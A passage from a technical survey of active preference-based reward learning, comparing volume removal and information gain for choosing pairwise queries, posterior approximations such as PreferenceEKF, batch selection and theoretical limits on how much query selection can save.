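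This would be a good score if people never made mistakes. Each answer would eliminate every set of weights that conflicts with it, and the best query would eliminate half of the remaining sets. The information gain would then be h(p̄), which ranks two-way queries in the same order as this score. When answers are noisy, the amount removed includes probability that every hypothesis loses in equal proportion, and rescaling restores that probability.

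Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with identical outcomes maximises volume removal. In the two-way case the proof takes a few lines. The expression 2p̄(1 − p̄) is never greater than one half, and it reaches one half when p̄ = 0.5. If A and B are identical, every reward function gives each a probability of 0.5, so p̄ is 0.5 and no query can score higher. The information gain of this query is zero, the lowest possible value. With K identical options, the amount removed is 1 − 1/K, which is again the maximum. (The printed proof averages squared probabilities where it should square the average, but the theorem holds either way.)

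For two-way comparisons, both the volume removed and the entropy of the answer depend only on p̄ and rise as p̄ approaches 0.5. Volume removal therefore ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move. If all speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second are equally likely to be the preferred one, the robot can halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A person who always answered correctly would rule out half the speeds, but real people can't tell these two apart.

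Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues think this is because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck before it reaches the true maximum, and the pairs where it stops can be informative. They also tried letting people answer "about equal". In their model, a person who sees two identical outcomes gives this answer 46 percent of the time. The three answers are no longer equally likely, and identical outcomes no longer have the highest score. Another remedy is to look for two probable reward functions that disagree strongly and show the person the best outcome under each. *APReL*, a software library for robot reward learning (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), includes this rule alongside volume removal and information gain.

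### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: controlling an abstract linear system, driving on a road with another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. The reward functions had four to six features. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights and simulated a person with each. The system chose every query from 500,000 random pairs, and they measured the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights drawn from the posterior. The system learned faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not "about equal" was allowed as an answer. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially at the start, although they made only slightly fewer than with random selection.

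These simulated people answered exactly as the system assumed they would, so the result mainly confirms the mathematics. The researchers also recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also found fewer of those pairs indistinguishable, although this difference was significant only in the simulations. After each simulation, they watched the best behaviour under each of the two learned reward functions and, on average, preferred the behaviour from the function learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

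The participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand, to encourage consistent answers, so their answers may have been less noisy than people's usually are. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a participant in a separate study of the robot arm found it "tricky" to work out what the volume-removal questions meant.

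The study with real people did not include random selection, but *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) compared it with information gain. Ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person had privately assigned scores to the targets, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. It modelled the reward as a smooth function of speed and angle (a Gaussian process), whose peak can be anywhere. After 15 questions chosen by information gain, this model predicted 74 percent of the answers to random test questions, against 62 percent after 15 random questions. People rated the resulting shots 6.9 out of 9 on average, against 5.1 with random questions. With five test questions per person, the difference in accuracy is about six answers out of 50, so the ratings are a useful second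 measure.

The same study shows how much the method depends on the reward model. With a linear reward model, information gain also reached only 62 percent, and its shots scored just 3.4. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed or angle, so this system kept choosing comparisons between shots at the edges of the range and could not learn that someone wanted a target in the middle.

The advantage over random selection also depends on which outcomes the learned reward function has to score. Bıyık and colleagues tested the smooth model in simulation on a deliberately varied set of trajectories, and choosing questions by information gain clearly led to faster learning. They note that random selection could look as good or better on a test set of random trajectories. Random selection draws its training questions from the same kind of trajectory, although most of these are uninteresting,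 such as a car edging back and forth.

### When little uncertainty remains

A simple approximation shows how the best query changes as the system learns. Suppose that all the plausible reward functions predict nearly the same p for some pair. We can then expand h around the average:

h(p) ≈ h(p̄) + h′(p̄)(p − p̄) + ½h″(p̄)(p − p̄)².

Averaging over the posterior removes the linear term, because p − p̄ averages to zero, and turns the squared term into a variance. If we measure entropy in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is 1.44 bits), then h″(p) = −1/(p(1 − p)). The gain h(p̄) − E[h(p)] becomes

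gain ≈ Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in the reward difference Δ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Var(p) is therefore about p̄²(1 − p̄)² Var(Δ), and

gain ≈ ½ p̄(1 − p̄) Var(Δ).

For the pair with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the Var(p) formula gives 0.115 bits, close to the exact 0.119. For 0.95 and 0.05, it gives 0.58 bits instead of 0.71, because the formula is less accurate when the disagreement is large.

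The ensemble rule that Christiano and colleagues used for their backflip system ranks pairs by Var(p) alone. It omits the formula's division by p̄(1 − p̄), so it undervalues pairs with lopsided predictions.

Under the second version of the formula, a pair is informative when its reward difference is uncertain and its predicted probability is near 0.5. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25 for a predicted tie and 0.0475 when p̄ is 0.95, so a pair with p̄ = 0.95 needs about five times as much variance in its reward difference to be as informative as a predicted tie. With linear rewards, the system therefore looks for two outcomes with equal expected rewards that differ as much as possible along the directions in which the weights are still uncertain. This is close to D-optimal design, an older criterion for planning regression experiments.

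A predicted tie is easy for the person at the start and hard later on. Suppose that at the start the system's estimate of Δ is bell-shaped around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate doesn't favor either outcome, but the person probably has a strong preference. On average, the person picks the better outcome about 95 percent of the time, and the answer gives about 0.8 bits. The approximation does not apply here, so these figures come from the full formula. After many answers the standard deviation might be 0.5. The best pair is still a predicted tie, but now the two outcomes are almost equally good for the person, who picks the better one only about 60 percent of the time. The answer gives about 0.04 bits, so it takes about twenty late answers to match one early answer.

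The system could avoid near-ties only by finding pairs that differ more along the uncertain directions. Such pairs are limited because, for example, a car's top speed restricts how much two options can differ. A score that ignores answer noise allows near-ties from the beginning, when better questions are still available.

"Easy" here means only that the person has a strong preference. Two long reports can differ greatly in quality and still take an hour to compare, and the Bradley-Terry model does not account for that effort. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood something it has already learned.

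### Choosing one query at a time

Ideally, a system would account for all later queries when choosing each one. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for large problems. Systems therefore choose greedily, taking the query with the highest immediate expected gain and updating the posterior before choosing again.

Greedy choice is guaranteed to do reasonably well when all the queries are chosen before any are answered. The guarantee relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which adding a query to a list never reveals more than adding it to part of that list. Information gain is submodular if the answers are independent of each other given the reward function. The answers can then overlap in what they reveal, but an answer that reveals nothing on its own will also add nothing when combined with others.

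Bıyık and colleagues used this property to argue that a greedy sequence of queries ln(1/ε) times as long as the best sequence reveals at least 1 − ε times as much information. A greedy sequence of the same length would reveal at least 63 percent as much, and one three times as long would reveal at least 95 percent. The argument assumes a finite set of candidate queries and no error in computing the gains.

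However, a stronger condition matters when a system sees each answer before choosing the next query, instead of working from a fixed list. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) studied this condition, which requires that a query's expected gain never rise, whatever the answers so far have been. Information gain does not meet it, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues say in the longer version of the 2019 work, which drops the guarantee.

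In an invented example of the problem, a ticket seller's customer cares about either films or music, and within that interest prefers either old or new works, with all four combinations equally likely. Offered a cinema ticket or a concert ticket, customers choose their own interest 90 percent of the time, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Offered an old or a new film, film lovers always choose the kind they prefer and music lovers choose at random, so the expected gain is 0.5 bits. Offering an old or a new concert also gives 0.5 bits. But once the customer has chosen the cinema ticket, the expected gain from the film question rises to 0.9 bits.

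In this example, it also helps to choose the second question based on the first answer. Asking about the tickets first and then about whichever interest the customer chose reveals 1.43 bits, while two questions fixed in advance reveal at most 1.03 bits.

Greedy choice finds this sequence only because 0.53 is more than 0.5. If customers chose their own interest 85 percent of the time, the ticket question would give only 0.39 bits. A greedy system would then start with the question about old or new films and gain 1 bit from two questions, whereas starting with the ticket question would give it 1.24.

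### When to stop asking

Each question takes the person's time, so a system also needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each query from its information gain and stop when the result is not positive for any query. Volume removal would need changes to work with this rule, because a tie always removes half the volume, however much the system already knows.

Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that this rule is optimal, meaning that if no single query is worth its cost, no series of queries is either. The proof assumes that a later answer can never be worth more than the best available query is worth now. This holds for queries fixed in advance but can fail when queries are chosen based on earlier answers. Suppose each question to the ticket seller's customer costs 0.6 bits. With 90 percent reliability, no first question is worth more than 0.53 bits, so under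 the rule no question is asked. Yet the best two questions together reveal 1.43 bits and cost 1.2. The rule is a sensible approximation, but it can stop too early when one answer would show what to ask next.

The rule also requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues avoided this decision in their simulations. They assigned a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. They then used 100 simulated people to set the overall level of the cost so that questioning would stop at about the point where learning levelled off. When they applied the rule to 100 new simulated people, in all four tasks it stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. But they had worked out the cost from the desired stopping point, and the new people came from the same distribution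 as the old ones, so the test is weak evidence about whether the rule would make good use of a real person's time.

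## Computing the criterion: sampling reward functions, searching for pairs and asking in batches

The averages over the posterior in the formula h(p̄) − E[h(p)] can't be computed exactly, even for linear rewards, so a system estimates them from a sample of reward functions. Scoring a pair is then easy, but drawing the sample gets harder as the reward model grows. For large neural networks, sampling is the main obstacle to using the criterion.

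### One round of questioning

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, describe the procedure for robots with linear reward functions. If the robot asks one question at a time, each round has four steps:

1. Draw M sets of weights from the current posterior.
2. For each candidate pair, compute the probabilities p₁ to p_M that a person with each set of weights would choose A, and use them to score the pair.
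3. Show the person the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

The score is the information-gain formula with sample averages in place of the exact ones:

gain ≈ h((p₁ + … + p_M)/M) − (h(p₁) + … + h(p_M))/M.

Suppose M is 4 and the four sampled people would choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The average probability is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The four separate entropies average 0.70 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.29 bits.

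The score approaches the true information gain as M grows, but small samples are unreliable. When little uncertainty remains, the gain is proportional to the variance of p, and a variance estimated from M samples from a bell-shaped distribution has a typical relative error of √(2/(M − 1)). This error is 4 percent for the 1,000 samples that Biyik and colleagues used, 14 percent for 100 and 71 percent for five. Five sets of weights also differ along at most four directions, so a score computed from them misses uncertainty in any other direction.

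N outcomes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs, and a system that uses 1,000 sampled reward functions computes about 500 million probabilities per round. With 10,000 outcomes it would compute about 50 billion. Systems usually avoid this by scoring a random subset of the pairs.

The system can compute each outcome's reward once under each sampled reward function, so the number of reward calculations grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes, N. With 1,000 outcomes and 1,000 samples, it needs a million calculations. Evaluating each pair then takes only subtraction and a few simple functions. If the reward model is a large network, computing the rewards is likely to take most of the computation, because even 1,000 outcomes and 100 sampled networks require 100,000 network evaluations.

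### Representing the posterior in small models

For linear rewards, Biyik and colleagues draw the sample with a Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, the algorithm proposes a nearby set of weights. It always moves there if the proposal is more probable than the current set, and moves with probability one half if the proposal is half as probable. Over a long walk, the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. The algorithm needs only ratios of probabilities, so it can skip the final rescaling in Bayes' rule.

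A Gaussian process does not need weights. It assumes that outcomes with similar features have similar rewards, and it gives a mean and a variance for the reward of any outcome. For the mini-golf robot, Bıyık and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable rewards given the answers and fits a bell-shaped distribution around them. They could then calculate the information gain approximately without sampling. For a predicted tie, their formula reduces to

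gain ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + 0.92 g/σ²),

where g is the variance of the reward difference and σ² measures the noise in the person's judgement. If g is a tenth of σ², the answer gives 0.04 bits. If they are equal it gives 0.28 bits, and if g is ten times σ² it gives 0.69.

For neural networks, the two most common methods are ensembles and dropout. With an ensemble, like the one in the backflip system, the separately trained networks serve as samples from the posterior. Dropout takes less compute because it requires training only one network. The system switches off a random part of that network for each prediction, so each random choice gives a slightly different reward function. However, Zhou and Biyik cite several papers that found dropout to be a poor approximation of the posterior.

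### What fails as parameters multiply

A Gaussian process gets slower with every answer because its calculations use a matrix with two rows for each comparison. Computing time grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so twice as many answers take eight times as long. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used comparisons to search for the best point of a standard test function. In two dimensions, their Gaussian-process method completed about 850 queries in ten hours. In ten dimensions it ran out of memory after 650, and in 50 dimensions they considered it infeasible. A neural network with a simpler measure of uncertainty completed all 4,000 queries in ten dimensions.

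The memory failure may be due more to the software than to Gaussian processes, because a matrix for 650 comparisons takes about 14 megabytes and the computer had 13 gigabytes. The slowdown is more fundamental, and so is the heavy computation the method needs when outcomes have many features, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

Neural networks handle many features, but the posterior over their weights is harder to represent. A Gaussian posterior over n weights needs a covariance matrix with n² entries, which record how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights are correlated. A network with 5,000 weights needs 25 million entries, which is manageable, but one with a billion weights would need a billion billion.

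Sampling without a bell-shaped approximation avoids the matrix but takes many steps. One remedy is to treat only the output layer as uncertain. Cercola and colleagues did this with about 512 weights on top of a small language model, which gives a matrix of about 262,000 entries. The posterior then leaves out any uncertainty about the features that the rest of the network computes.

### PreferenceEKF

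Zhou and Biyik shrink the problem differently. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets all of a network's weights change, but only along 200 directions. It first saves 200 snapshots of the weights while training the network on eight comparisons. It then extracts the directions from these snapshots and describes every later network by how far it has moved along each one. The covariance matrix therefore has only 40,000 entries, however large the network is.

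An extended Kalman filter updates this posterior after each answer. Kalman filters are commonly used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here, the filter tracks the network's position along the 200 directions. It predicts the probability of each answer, compares the prediction with the person's choice, and shifts its estimate in proportion to the error. Because the Bradley-Terry curve is not a straight line, the filter approximates it with its tangent at the current estimate.

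The tangent is steepest for predicted ties and almost flat for lopsided pairs, so an answer to a lopsided pair changes the estimate very little. This is harmless if the prediction is right, but if the network is confidently wrong, the filter makes a much smaller correction than exact Bayesian updating would. Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem by recomputing the tangent several times for each answer.

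The experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, including running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. A program with a known reward function compared clips of 50 time steps and gave the wrong answer 5 to 15 percent of the time. The reward model had two hidden layers of 64 units. In each round, the system drew 100 networks from the posterior and scored a pool of 150,000 pairs. It asked 60 questions in total.

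Those 60 answers and the eight from the start carry at most 68 bits, but finding a direction in 200 dimensions to within 0.1 radians takes about 660 bits. The system therefore cannot have learned all 200 numbers accurately. If it predicts well, either most of the numbers matter little or the starting network was already close enough.

#### Accuracy and speed

PreferenceEKF predicted well. In one test with three runs per method and 100 sampled networks, it assigned the correct answers to new questions a geometric mean probability of about 0.77. An ensemble of 100 networks assigned them 0.73 and dropout 0.49, which is slightly worse than guessing. With only five networks, PreferenceEKF's lead was larger, at 0.80 against 0.60 for the ensemble and 0.46 for dropout.

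PreferenceEKF was also much faster, finishing all 60 rounds in 12 minutes, about a fifth of the time a five-network ensemble took. A Laplace approximation for the whole network took almost six hours, and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer took 13. With random questions PreferenceEKF took ten minutes, so choosing the questions accounted for only about two of its 12 minutes.

PreferenceEKF gets much of its speed from updating only on the newest answer, whereas the other methods retrain on all the answers so far. When Zhou and Biyik limited the others to a similar amount of computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn. Last-layer Monte Carlo still learned well but remained slower than PreferenceEKF.

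#### What choosing the questions added

The table compares the five methods by the area under their learning curves, which reflects both how fast a method learns and how good its final predictions are. The last column shows PreferenceEKF's lead over each method when both used information gain to choose questions.

| Method | Gain from selection over random questions | p-value of that gain | Lead of PreferenceEKF |
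|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer Monte Carlo | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing questions by the entropy of the answer and by disagreement between the sampled networks. They report that information gain was the only criterion with which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. This supports the theoretical case for subtracting answer noise. Dropout counts as doing at least as well here, although it did slightly worse on average, because the difference was no larger than chance could explain.

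Selecting questions made no significant difference for PreferenceEKF. It was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble and gained only 0.01 from selection, so even with random questions it would have beaten the ensemble with selected ones. In this experiment, improving the posterior helped more than improving the questions. One possible reason is that the test questions resembled the random training questions, which tends to favour random selection.

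Three further results limit what we can conclude. When the answers came from crowds of real people, all the methods predicted poorly, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak cannot represent. When they used the learned rewards to train behaviour, better predictions did not lead to visibly better performance. PreferenceEKF was also sensitive to three noise settings, and 60 answers would provide little data for tuning them.

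The largest doubt is whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's foundation models, which Zhou and Biyik say is unclear. They applied it to video, using a pretrained network to turn each clip into 512 features. It performed about as well as an ensemble, but the filter covered only the small network on top of those features, and the approach needed 150 comparisons to start instead of eight.

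### Building a pair or picking one from a pool

Scoring a pool finds the best pair in the pool, but a better pair may exist outside it. Query synthesis instead constructs the two outcomes. Early robotics systems did this by searching over every action in both trajectories at once. When Biyik and colleagues repeated this with information gain, each query took between 36 and 146 seconds to produce on four simulated tasks, and on a fifth, a robot arm, the method could not produce queries in reasonable time. The method also learned poorly on two of the four tasks because the search failed to find good pairs.

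Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, found a way to construct a pair with much less computation. They represent each item as a point in space and assume that people prefer items close to their own ideal point. If the posterior for the ideal point is bell-shaped, the answer is hardest to predict when the pair's midpoint lies at the posterior mean, and least noisy when the line between the two items follows the direction of greatest uncertainty. That leaves only the distance between the items, which a one-dimensional search finds.

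Scoring a whole pool of P pairs in d dimensions takes roughly P/d times as many operations as this construction, or about 500 times as many for 100 items in ten dimensions. The construction may miss the best pair because it treats the two terms of the information gain separately. In simulations, however, it learned faster than scoring a fixed pool.

Nadagouda and colleagues search for the right distance between items because they assume, unusually, that people answer unreliably both when two items are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare on a common basis. Under the Bradley-Terry version of their model, a system would favour items as far apart as possible.

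*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves that a system can learn a linear reward function efficiently if it constructs its own pairs, but that learning from pairs it does not choose is generally hard when the answers are noisy. The paper acknowledges the common objection that people may be unable to make sense of artificial outcomes, but argues that active methods can still save a lot of annotation work.

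The objection is more serious for some kinds of outcome than for others. Someone can watch a robot run with any controller settings, but a point in a language model's feature space does not come with a text, and there may be no text with exactly those features. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore had to return to choosing from a pool when they applied their method to summaries of Reddit posts.

The researchers looked for real pairs whose midpoint and difference were both close to the ideal, then computed the exact information gain for this shortlist. Simply replacing each constructed item with its nearest real neighbour works badly, because the two real items may differ in quite another direction. For one randomly chosen user and summaries described by 128 features, the shortlist gave accuracy comparable to scoring every pair and took less time. The speedup is modest, because scoring 20 percent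 of the pairs can be at most five times as fast as scoring them all.

A pool can also grow during learning. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tests one method that picks from a fixed set of trajectories and another that generates new pairs with the controller it has learned so far. With the first method, 20 well-chosen comparisons produced a controller that performed about as well as one trained on 280.

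### Asking in batches

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) points out that a system that chooses one query at a time keeps the person waiting while it computes. Such a system also cannot use several annotators at once, because every query depends on the previous answer. Choosing ten queries together solves both problems, but the ten with the highest scores make a bad batch.

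Small changes to a pair hardly change its information gain, so the pairs with the next-highest scores are usually near-copies of the best one. In the earlier example of two equally likely groups that give A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, one answer provides 0.71 bits. Asking the same question twice provides 0.88 bits in total, so the second answer adds only 0.17. Adding the individual scores of ten copies gives 7.1 bits, but their answers can't provide more than 1 bit because they only distinguish between two groups.

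Ideally, the system would choose the ten queries that together give the most information. Even with the pool reduced to the 200 best pairs, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten, so Biyik and colleagues tested several shortcuts. These measure how similar two queries are by comparing their feature differences, φ(A) − φ(B), since with linear rewards nothing else about a pair affects the answer.

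One shortcut sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. Another, successive elimination, finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score and repeats this until ten are left. The third uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. For two queries with scores g₁ and g₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the simplest version gives the set a weight of

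g₁² g₂² (1 − s²).

A pair of identical queries has a weight of zero. Two queries that each score 0.7 bits and have a similarity of 0.9 get a weight of 0.05. If the second query scores 0.5 bits but the similarity is 0.1, the weight rises to 0.12, so the more varied pair ranks higher. The system builds the batch by adding one query at a time.

In simulations with 100 reward functions and noiseless answers, the determinantal method learned fastest on four of five tasks, and successive elimination was best on the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries did worst overall. The batch methods took 3 to 4 seconds per query, compared with 36 to 146 for building each pair from scratch. Choosing from a pool, rather than batching, accounts for part of that difference. A batch of ten took about 30 seconds to choose, mostly for sampling and scoring, so choosing queries one at a time from the same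 pool would probably have taken about as long for each query.

Similarity between feature differences is an imperfect measure of redundancy. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the difference, so the formula treats the swapped question as very different even though it is the same. Two pairs can also differ only in features whose weights the system has already learned.

A more direct method is to build the batch one query at a time, always adding the query that most increases the information expected from the whole batch. The guarantee for greedy selection holds here because no answers arrive while the batch is being chosen. Ten two-way answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so choosing a batch of ten from 200 candidates with 1,000 samples takes about 400 million operations, roughly as many as scoring the pool once. Each additional query doubles the work, which rules the method out for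 batches of hundreds.

The main drawback of batches, even varied ones, is that the tenth query is chosen without knowing the first nine answers. Larger batches save computing time but need more answers to reach the same accuracy. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them as learning proceeds, because the first queries are the most informative.

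## How much good selection saves as dimension grows

Choosing queries well can raise the information in each answer, but only up to the maximum one answer can provide. If the best available pairs yield c bits per answer and random pairs average b bits, selection can reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of at most c/b. For example, if random pairs average 0.5 bits and the maximum is 1 bit, selection can at most halve the number of questions.

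The information gained from a random pair depends on the ratio of answers already collected to dimensions. Assume for now that the person never makes mistakes, that the pairs differ in random directions, and that the system starts out equally uncertain about every direction. The first answer then yields one bit. When the system has a tenth as many answers as dimensions, the next answer still yields about 0.97 bits, because a new pair differs mostly in directions that the earlier pairs did not cover. When it has as many answers as dimensions, the next one yields about 0.7 bits.

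Random questions become wasteful only when the answers greatly outnumber the dimensions. With a million equally uncertain dimensions and 40,000 answers, perfect selection would save about 1 percent of the questions. Theorists have proved large savings for systems with enough answers to learn the reward function precisely.

### Bisection

Suppose a car's passenger gives speed a weight of w and distance from other cars a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. Ride A is faster by one unit, and ride B keeps three more units of distance. The passenger picks A if w is greater than 3(1 − w), that is, if w is above 0.75. Other pairs of rides test other thresholds.

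A system that chooses its questions can always test the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so n answers leave a range of 2⁻ⁿ, and narrowing it to ε takes log₂(1/ε) answers. If the thresholds are random instead, n answers leave an average range of 2/(n + 2), so the number of answers is of order 1/ε. To reach a range of 0.01, bisection needs 7 answers and random questions need about 198. By the hundredth random question, the range is about 0.02, so the system can already predict the answers to about 98 percent of the questions it might draw.

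This agrees with the ceiling on the saving. The 198 random answers supply about 7 bits in total, or 0.036 bits each. An answer can supply at most 1 bit, which is 28 times as much, so supplying the same 7 bits would take at least 7 answers, about 1/28 of 198.

With more features, a system can search for each weight in turn. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* proves that this takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions for m weights. The √m is there because errors in separate weights add up, so each weight must be accurate to about ε/√m. For random pairs, the paper uses a standard result from learning theory that about (m + log(1/δ))/ε noiseless answers are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of future answers, with probability 1 − δ. The two results measure error differently, so only their growth is comparable. Selection replaces 1/ε with a logarithm, but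 the number of questions still grows at least in proportion to m in both cases.

Predicting answers is also easier than learning the weights. The paper gives the example of a source of pairs in which the second outcome is always better on every feature. If no weight is negative, everyone picks the second outcome, so a system can predict every answer and still learn nothing about the weights. Selecting from this source would not help, because none of its pairs involves a trade-off. The system would have to construct pairs that do.

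### Ranking items in d dimensions

The best-known result on the advantage of choosing comparisons concerns rankings. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers n items at known positions in a d-dimensional space. Each person has an ideal point in that space and ranks the items by their distance from it, which makes most orders impossible. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order 100 items, so identifying an arbitrary order takes 525 bits. In ten dimensions, only about 10³⁰ of these orders are possible, and 100 bits are enough. In general, the number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d), so any method needs about 2d log₂ n answers.

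Jamieson and Nowak prove that a simple algorithm comes close to this bound on average. It adds the items in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers do not settle it. Once the algorithm has ranked k items, the answers confine the ideal point to a small region. Comparing a new item with an old one is informative only if the boundary between "closer to the new item" and "closer to the old item" crosses that region, which happens with probability of order d/k². There are k old items, so the new item needs about d/k questions. Summed over all n items, this is of order d log n.

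Choosing pairs at random takes far more questions. At least d particular pairs mark the edges of the final region, and the sample has to include all of them. In ten dimensions, a random sample needs more than 93 percent of the pairs to have an even chance of this, or over 4,600 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 items. In simulations with 100 items and between one and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the lower bound. In ten dimensions, twice the bound would be about 200 questions.

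Most of this gap comes from requiring the exact ranking. A system that can tolerate a fraction ε of pairs in the wrong order, say 3 percent, can skip the last few boundary pairs, and then needs only on the order of d/ε random questions. The advantage over sorting also disappears as the dimension grows. With 99 or more dimensions, 100 items in general position can appear in any order, so finding the ranking takes 525 bits again.

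### What noise does to bisection

Jamieson and Nowak extend their algorithm to people whose probability of answering wrongly is at most p, where p is below one half. The algorithm repeats each question and takes a majority vote, which raises the total number of questions to the order of d(1 − 2p)⁻² log²(n/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The factor (1 − 2p)⁻² is 4 if a quarter of the answers are wrong and 25 if 40 percent are. For fixed p and δ, the total still grows with only the square of the logarithm of n.

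One person may repeat the same mistake, however, so another version of the algorithm asks about items that probably rank between the two in question. Jamieson and Nowak tested this version on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. It asked about 14.5 percent of the pairs when they placed the signals in two dimensions and 18.5 percent in three. In two dimensions that was roughly 700 questions, although noiseless answers would in principle have needed only about 24 bits. Its two-dimensional rankings contradicted the human judgements on 31 percent of pairs. The signals' positions, which came from the same judgements, already contradicted 23 percent of them, so the algorithm added only eight percentage points of error.

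The logarithmic scaling holds here because p stays below one half however similar the items are. It fails in the Bradley-Terry model because bisection selects near-ties, where p is close to one half. How much selection can save therefore depends on how reliably people judge near-ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that slight preferences are inconsistent, which fits the Bradley-Terry assumption better than a fixed error rate.

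### Fisher information and optimal design

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer can pin down the weights once the estimate is already close. For a linear reward function, Liu and colleagues note that fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between the two outcomes. Write v for the vector of these differences and p for the probability of choosing the first outcome. The Fisher information of the answer is then the matrix

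p(1 − p) vvᵀ.

It is large along directions in which the outcomes differ a lot, and zero along directions in which they don't differ.

These matrices add up over answers. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on making decisions from preference data, gives the resulting bell-shaped approximation to the posterior. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

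G = I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) vᵢvᵢᵀ.

Statisticians have several criteria for choosing measurements that make G large. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of G, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid that contains the plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward difference.

As the uncertainty shrinks, greedy information gain and D-optimal design end up choosing the same pairs. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of G by 1 + p(1 − p)Var(Δ), where Δ is the pair's reward difference. The entropy of a bell-shaped posterior falls by half the logarithm of this factor, or about ½ p(1 − p)Var(Δ) when the variance is small. Information gain has the same small-uncertainty limit.

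### Why n answers give only (d/2) log₂ n bits

The same approximation limits what any selection rule can achieve. The information from n answers is ½ log₂ det G, and the determinant is the product of the d eigenvalues of G, which measure precision along d perpendicular directions. Each answer adds p(1 − p)|v|² to the sum of the eigenvalues. This is at most L²/4 if L is the greatest length of v. For a given sum, the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so

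information ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + nL²/(4d)).

When n is large, the right-hand side grows like (d/2) log₂ n, so doubling the number of answers adds only d/2 bits. With ten dimensions, going from 1,000 answers to 2,000 adds 5 bits, or 0.005 bits per additional answer, even if the system chooses every pair perfectly.

Halving the error in all d weights takes d bits, so it takes four times as many answers. To see the total cost, suppose the two outcomes in a pair typically differ by about 1 on each feature. After n answers spread evenly over all directions, each weight has a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)), and the squared errors of the d weights add up to d/(n p(1 − p)). Let s be the typical reward difference between two random outcomes, which in this setting equals the length of the weight vector. If the total error has to be a fraction ε of that length, then

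n ≈ d / (p(1 − p) s² ε²).

Learning a preference in d dimensions to within error ε takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons, whether the system chooses its pairs or draws them at random. *Learning Linear Utility Functions* cites a matching result for random pairs with Bradley-Terry answers. After n comparisons, the error falls in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the pairs vary in every direction.

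*Learning Linear Utility Functions* also gives an active algorithm for noisy answers, which repeats each bisection question and takes a majority vote. With Bradley-Terry noise, it needs about 16m/ε² repeats of every question, times a factor that depends on the desired confidence. The proof multiplies this by the number of different questions, about m log(√m/ε), but the theorem omits that factor. With or without it, the number of comparisons grows at least as fast with precision as it does for random pairs.

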